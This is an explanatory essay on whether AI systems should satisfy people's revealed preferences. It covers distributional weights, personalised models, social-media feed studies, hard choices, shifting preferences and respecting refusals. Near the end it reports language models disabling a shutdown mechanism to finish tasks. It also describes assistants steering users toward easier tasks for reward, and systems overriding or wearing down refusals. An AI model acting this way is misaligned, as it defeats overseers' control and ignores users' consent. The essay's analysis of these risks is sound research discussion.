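The number *ε* sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At *ε* = 0, every dollar counts equally, as in a market. Logarithmic benefits correspond to *ε* = 1. With that value and a reference of $20,000, the richer person's weight is 0.1, so their $400 counts as $40 against the poorer person's $199, which restores the true ratio of one to five.

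The right value of *ε* is uncertain, and the choice of value makes a large difference. At *ε* = 2, the richer person's $400 would count as only $4. Wealth is also only a rough guide to need, since a rich person with a serious illness may gain more from a medical chatbot than a poor person in good health. Applying the weights would also mean asking users about their money, which raises a privacy problem.

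### Efficiency first, redistribution later

Many economists would object to distributional weights for a different reason. They think companies should make whatever people will pay most for, and governments should deal with inequality through taxes and benefits.

Suppose again that a developer can build one of two features at the same cost. One is worth $199 to the poorer person and the other $400 to the richer person. The developer builds the feature for the richer person, and the government then takes $300 from that person and gives it to the poorer one.

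| | Richer person's gain | Poorer person's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for the poorer person | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Feature for the richer person, no transfer | 0.0020 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| Feature for the richer person, with a transfer of $300 | 0.0005 | 0.0149 | 0.0154 |

Both people do better with the transfer than if the developer had built the feature for the poorer person. The poorer person would rather have $300 than a feature worth $199 to them. They can also spend the money on what they need most, which a software company is unlikely to know.

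Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the general theorem behind this argument. For any final distribution a society wants, there is some starting distribution of wealth from which a perfect market would reach it. In theory, a government could therefore adjust what people start with and then let them trade.

The argument works only if the transfer happens. Without it, the total benefit is 0.002, the worst result in the table. A government may lack the votes to make the transfer, and no government can tax an AI company's rich users in one country to pay its poor users in another. Taxes also discourage some work. Defenders of market weights reply that distributional weights have the same fault, because they also make being rich less rewarding.

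The theorem also requires conditions that real markets don't meet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several: everyone has the same information, trading costs nothing, no company has market power, and people can trade everything they value, including the effects of their actions on others. They add that some things, such as the right to fair treatment, can't be fully traded. A cash payment might compensate someone for a missing feature in a photo editor, but it would be a poor substitute for a medical chatbot that recognised the symptoms of people like them.

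The case for market weights is therefore strongest for ordinary conveniences in a country that actually redistributes money. It is also an argument about how a company should spend its effort. It gives no reason to count a heavy user's reactions more than anyone else's when nobody pays per suggestion.

### Separate models for separate groups

Often the developer doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If the chatbot gives A to the six users who want a short answer and B to the four at risk, the six gain 1 each and nobody loses. The total is then 6 higher than if everyone got B, whereas giving everyone A would make it 14 lower.

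Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A developer can group people by background or by patterns in their choices and fit a reward model to each group. It can also place each user on a few common scales, such as a taste for brevity, and estimate the user's position from a handful of choices. The chatbot can offer several answers and let the user pick, or it can choose one at random to reflect the range of opinion.

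Choosing answers at random preserves variety, but doesn't match each person with the answer that suits them. If the chatbot gave each of the ten users A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the expected total effect would be 0.6 × −14 = −8.4, which is still worse than always giving B.

Sorting people has to be fairly accurate too. Suppose the chatbot puts a share *e* of each group in the wrong one. The total effect is then

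$$6\,(1 - e) - 4 \times 5\,e = 6 - 26\,e$$

This falls to zero when *e* is about 23%. Above that, the chatbot would do better to give everyone B. The threshold depends on how much people have at stake, and the choices used to sort them into groups may not show that. A cautious developer could give A only to users who are very unlikely to be at risk.

Smaller groups also supply less data, so people with the most unusual needs would get the least reliable models. Halpern and colleagues mention the concern that personalised models could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, and say some researchers want to limit personalisation for this reason. A model fitted to one person reflects only that person's choices, even when the decisions affect others. A landlord with a personal screening tool, for example, would get recommendations closer to the landlord's own tastes, including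 any prejudices.

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. An AI system that moderates a forum either removes a post or leaves it up for everybody, and a system that times traffic lights can't set a different schedule for each driver. When people want different things from such a decision, someone has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

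## Whether satisfying people's choices is the right aim

Suppose that a developer has dealt with every difficulty so far. Users know what they are choosing, they have good alternatives, and the developer has found a fair way to combine their choices. The developer still needs a reason to build an AI system that gives people what they choose. The usual reason is an argument with three premises:

1. People's choices show what they prefer.
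2. Satisfying people's preferences is good for them, or at least respects them.
3. An AI system should do what is good for people, or what respects them.

If all three are true, an AI system should satisfy the preferences that people's choices show.

The argument works only if "preference" means the same thing throughout. If a preference is a pattern in someone's choices, then choices reveal preferences by definition, but it is hard to see why satisfying that pattern should be good for the person. If a preference is a mental state, it is easier to see why satisfying it would be good for them, but their choices may not reveal it.

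Respecting people is also different from benefiting them. Selling cigarettes to an adult probably does the buyer no good, but many people would find it disrespectful to refuse. A defender of the argument can therefore admit that people often choose badly and still hold that a system should defer to them.

### Impulse and habit

The smart pantry that stocks up on Doritos comes from *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023). In the full version, the owner has already compromised by keeping a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that every bag gets eaten and orders larger ones, until the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry's predictions of what the owner will eat are excellent throughout.

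The inversion problem is how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to reading sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long an echo takes to return, and the crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. More echoes would not remove the need for the physics, just as more data on snacking would improve predictions of what someone will eat without showing which snacks they regret. A company that only wanted to sell more snacks would not have this problem, because it would care only about behaviour.

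An audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe, suggests that the problem is real. Facebook's news feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race in the United States, or friends of another religion in India, even after the auditors allowed for how much the content interested the user. Yet users said they valued both groups' posts about equally when the auditors asked them directly. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same bias, and people think harder about whom to befriend than about which post to stop at. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

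However, a developer can't simply ignore quick choices. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that habits usually serve people well, and that in familiar situations a practised response can be better than a considered one. A programmer who accepts a closing bracket without thinking, for example, has still chosen well. The researchers suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. Where the two suggest different preferences, the developer can ask a small sample of users what they wanted and apply the answers to similar users and items.

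Such corrections can help even when they are incomplete. People click on the top search result partly because it is at the top, and search engine designers improved their rankings by correcting for this, although they know little else about what a searcher is thinking. For most other habits and impulses, Kleinberg and colleagues say, nobody has yet worked out how large the correction should be.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

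*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with the tweets users said they wanted. At the time, the algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to react to them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

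The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers typically vary.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| How much users wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Users therefore favoured the algorithm in their behaviour, but in their answers they favoured it only slightly overall and disfavoured it on politics. The political tweets it picked were angrier, and they made users feel worse about the other side.

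Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came mostly from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. It was also less hostile, mostly because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without narrowing the selection in this way. The study used only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked by the algorithm, so it can't show what a whole feed built on users' answers would be like.

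These results complicate the idea that people's slower judgements are better. Deliberation seemed to make people fairer to friends of another race or religion on Facebook, but it led them to screen out political opponents on Twitter. The survey answers may also be flawed, since some people say they want what they think they ought to want. The study shows that behaviour and stated wishes differ, but it can't show which is closer to what users really prefer.

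Newer evidence suggests that much depends on which behaviour a company counts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. A language model labelled posts by which of 19 values, such as tradition or caring, they expressed. The team then measured the correlation between the values in the posts and the values each user reported holding.

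The accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well, with a correlation of −0.15. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for promotions was −0.20 for Democrats but 0.04 for Republicans.

Replies may explain part of this mismatch. The posts people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. The posts they replied to showed almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This explanation is tentative because the data on people's own reactions come from only 149 users,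 and Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replies cause the mismatch.

These findings show that a company can't treat every reaction as a request for more of the same. They don't show that choices in general are poor evidence of preference, because following an account and reposting a message are choices too.

### When there is no preference to reveal

Some choices show no preference because the person doesn't have one. In an example from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in occupied France has to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who needs him. He may know exactly what each course would achieve and still find neither better.

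Philosophers test whether two options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. Suppose the army offers the student a slightly more useful post. If his options had been exactly equal, this improvement would settle the matter, just as one extra coin would settle a choice between two identical piles. But the student is as torn as before, so the options were not equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls such options incommensurable. Revealed preference theory cannot represent them because it assumes that a person either prefers one option or is indifferent. Under the theory, whichever option the student picks is one he likes at least as much as the other.

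The logit rule has the same limitation. Suppose people choose between reply A and reply B half the time each, and choose A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A 95% of the time. Under the rule, A and B have the same value, so people should also choose A+ over B 95% of the time. If they do so only 55% of the time, A and B may be good in ways that people can't trade off against each other, or similar replies may be easier to compare.

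Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an annotator who finds two replies incomparable, but must pick a winner, may pick one today and the other next week. The annotator will then look irrational if we assume that everyone has a complete ranking. An "I can't compare these" button would prevent some of this, though tired annotators might press it to avoid thinking.

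Some hard choices matter so little that tossing a coin would be fine, such as Wang's choice between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. A coin toss seems wrong for the student, who needs to think about what kind of son and citizen to be. He may come to prefer one course by thinking about this, and his choice would then record a preference he formed while choosing. An AI adviser that scored each option and announced the winner would be reporting a preference that did not yet exist.

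A minority of philosophers think that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, and that a choice is hard when we can't tell which of these is true. Even on their view, the student's decision would be weak evidence of which option was better for him.

### Preferences that harm, and preferences that change

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* raises three problems for the claim that satisfying people's preferences is good for them. People want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and they may want little because they have never had much. False beliefs and poor alternatives explain many of these cases, but a smoker can know all the risks, have every chance to stop, and still smoke.

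A natural fix is to satisfy only the preferences that people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. One objection in the paper is that, on David Hume's view of reason, perfect information and logic are compatible with any goal, including hurting oneself. Some philosophers reply that a fully rational person would also have worthwhile goals, and would not devote their life to counting blades of grass at the cost of their health and friendships. But philosophers disagree about which goals are worthwhile, so a developer who adopted this standard would have to decide which ones count.

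*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and that a ranking of options leaves the reasons out. Suppose a woman always declines meetings on Friday afternoons because she collects her son from school. A system that has learned "no meetings on Friday afternoons" will keep declining them during the school holidays, and will accept a meeting on a Thursday afternoon when the school closes early. A system that knew her reason would get both right.

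They do think a single score works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade price against quality. They object to using one for an assistant that helps with everything. A defender could answer that a system may also learn people's reasons from their choices, if it sees enough varied choices. That would help with the woman's diary, but the defender would be conceding that the system should look for the reasons.

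Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. Suppose a reader accepts 60% of the long articles that a news app recommends and 40% of the short videos. After two months of nothing but videos, she would get used to them and accept 90%. Over a year, with one recommendation a month for simplicity, the expected numbers of acceptances are

$$\text{articles:}\quad 12 \times 0.6 = 7.2 \qquad\qquad \text{videos:}\quad 2 \times 0.4 + 10 \times 0.9 = 9.8$$

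An app that maximised a user's next acceptance would recommend articles. One that maximised her acceptances over the year would recommend videos and turn her into someone who likes them. This second app would serve her badly by the preferences she had in January but well by those she has in December.

Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in a 2024 paper on AI alignment with changing and influenceable reward functions. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, such as their initial ones or those they hold at each moment. Every one either allowed influence that people would not want or was too cautious to be much use. An app that always served the reader's January preferences would stop her from ever acquiring a taste for opera, and an app that avoided all influence could not recommend anything.

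An assistant could also influence what people ask it to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an assistant rewarded across many tasks earns more reward if it steers its user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy. A coding agent, for example, might persuade a programmer to choose a quick repair over a difficult one. They suggest designing the assistant to have no preference about which task it is given, while still doing its best at that task. Nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant reliably at scale.

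### Who may set a choice aside

Each of these objections is a reason to overrule users, but there are also good reasons to resist doing so. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that individuals usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who would interfere, and care more about the outcome. A company that overrules its users may also be mistaken or acting in its own interest.

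The economist Robert Sugden goes further and defends choice without claiming that people choose what is good for them. He argues that people may not have the consistent, rational preferences that economists assume when they try to correct people's mistakes. Someone who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front, may have no true preference between them. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden therefore values opportunity over welfare. On this view, people benefit from being able to get whatever they might want and are willing to pay for, even if they want different things on different days.

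For an AI system, Sugden's standard supports offering real alternatives and making it easy to switch. But a chatbot still has to give one answer first, and the standard doesn't determine which. Some people also want fewer opportunities. The owner of the smart pantry, for example, kept only small bags in the house on purpose.

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that uses people's choices to judge what is better for them but can exclude some of those choices. Under their method, A is better for someone than B if the person never picks B when A is available. If the person picks A in some conditions and B in others, the two stay unranked unless the analyst has good grounds for excluding some of the choices, such as evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

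Suppose a man sets his television at noon to switch off at eleven. At eleven, he cancels the setting and watches another episode.

| Choices that count | What the method concludes |
|---|---|
| Both | No ranking |
| Only the choice at noon | Going to bed is better for him |
| Only the choice at eleven | Watching another episode is better for him |

Suppose a man chooses at noon to go to bed early, then at eleven that night chooses to keep watching television. An analyst could exclude the later choice because the man was tired, or the earlier one because at lunchtime he had forgotten how much he enjoys his evenings. A streaming company would gain from excluding the noon choice, and a company that sells sleep trackers would gain from excluding the other. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the theory of preferences cannot settle which choice to exclude.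 The analyst also needs a view about what makes a life go well.

The man himself seems the best person to decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that people can correct a system's account of their preferences, and a television could ask him over breakfast whether to enforce the switch-off in future. If he could cancel the rule at eleven, it would be useless, so changes might take effect only the next day. This favours what he wants during the day over what he wants at night, but he would have agreed to it and could end it with a day's notice.

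### When the choice affects someone else

An AI system may have reason not to satisfy a preference even if doing so would benefit and respect the person who has it. Some preferences concern other people's private lives, such as whom they sleep with, and some are malicious. A malicious preference can be strong and well informed, as when a man wants help stalking a former partner.

Counting the victim's preferences too protects the victim only if those preferences outweigh everyone else's. If humiliating one person harms that person by 100 units and gives each of a million viewers 0.001 units of amusement, the viewers' total is 1,000 and the humiliation goes ahead. Rights exist partly to stop such sums from deciding what may be done to someone. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* makes a similar point about interests, since stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't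 entitle them to steal.

Under Mill's harm principle, people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. As a simple amendment, a system could defer to its users within that limit. But the limit can't come from the users' choices, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

### Refusal as evidence and refusal as decision

A refusal is evidence of what someone wants, but it can also be a decision that settles what others may do to them, whatever the evidence suggests. If a competent adult refuses an operation, the surgeon must not go ahead, even if the patient would probably be grateful afterwards.

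Suppose an assistant asks Ines whether it may read her private messages in order to draft replies. Records from similar users suggest that 95% of people like her would be better off if it did. Of those who would benefit, 20% refuse, perhaps because they are busy. Of those who would not, 90% refuse. Ines refuses, so the chance that she would benefit is now

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = 81\%$$

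Suppose reading the messages has a value of 1 for people who benefit and −2 for the others. The expected value to Ines is then 0.81 × 1 − 0.19 × 2 = 0.43. A system that maximised her expected benefit would lower its estimate from 95% to 81% after her refusal, but would still read her messages. A second refusal, if independent of the first, would lower the estimate to 48% and make the expected value negative, so Ines would have to refuse twice to stop the system.

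Combining data from many people can also lead a developer to override individual refusals. With these figures, 76.5% of users accept, so a developer might reasonably conclude that most people want the feature and switch it on for everyone. That would treat the other 23.5% as outvoted, although each of them was deciding only whether to allow access to their own messages.

A system can also wear people down. If someone who doesn't want a feature has a 10% chance of accepting it each time the system asks, out of weariness or by mistake, they have a 65% chance of accepting at least once in ten requests. Many products would treat that one acceptance as lasting permission, however many refusals came before it.

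In Cursor Tab, a programmer's refusal is both a decision and a training signal. A refused line stays out of the file, however confident the model was, and the refusal later counts against that line in training. The editor's design enforces the decision, so the reward doesn't have to. An agent that can send emails or delete files without asking has no such safeguard unless its developer builds one.

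A developer might instead try to teach a system to respect refusals by subtracting a penalty from its reward when it ignores them. But if the system expects to gain 11 by ignoring a refusal, a penalty of 10 will not deter it. Benavoli and colleagues reach a related conclusion about instructions to shut down. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some 2025 language models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Benavoli and colleagues' solution is to give the instruction strict priority. The system first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to choose among those that do, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience.

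Giving refusals strict priority also causes problems when the system is unsure what someone has refused. If a tiny chance of overriding a refusal outweighed every benefit, an assistant might never do anything. Someone who turns down a restaurant on Monday has probably not refused it permanently, so the system still has to infer from evidence how far a refusal extends. Some refusals should also not be binding. A driver can refuse a suggested route but should not be able to stop the car from braking for a pedestrian.

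### What else an AI system could aim at

Developers could ask people about their values and train a system on the answers. This avoids some of the effects of impulse, and people can state values that their circumstances never let them act on. But short statements are open to interpretation. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to "be helpful" could mean supplying the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. People can also answer with slogans such as "Family Values", which may reflect their political side more than what they care about.

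Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their role and agreed on by the people they affect. People already judge professionals this way. A good accountant serves clients' wishes but won't hide their income from the tax office, and if a client leaves angry, that doesn't show the accountant did a bad job. Such norms can protect people other than the user and can require an assistant to respect refusals. They also give some guidance when a user's preferences are changing or incomplete. But it is hard to agree on them. Accountants have had generations to work out their duties, while the general-purpose AI assistant is a new role, defined for now mostly by the companies that sell it.

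Edelman and colleagues want richer descriptions of values, which they call thick models of value. These would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values, so that a system could distinguish a lasting value from an addiction or a passing fashion. In a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in such a conversation, because a vote on what ChatGPT should recommend would divide people along familiar lines. Their answers then help to define how the AI should behave.

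Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. They say it restricts only the form that values can take and leaves the content to each person. But restricting the form may also restrict the content. One version would not count acquiring wealth as a value, on the grounds that people want money only for the sake of other things. Someone who grew up poor and is proud of having built a fortune might disagree, and would be in much the same position as the man whose eleven o'clock choice an analyst set aside.
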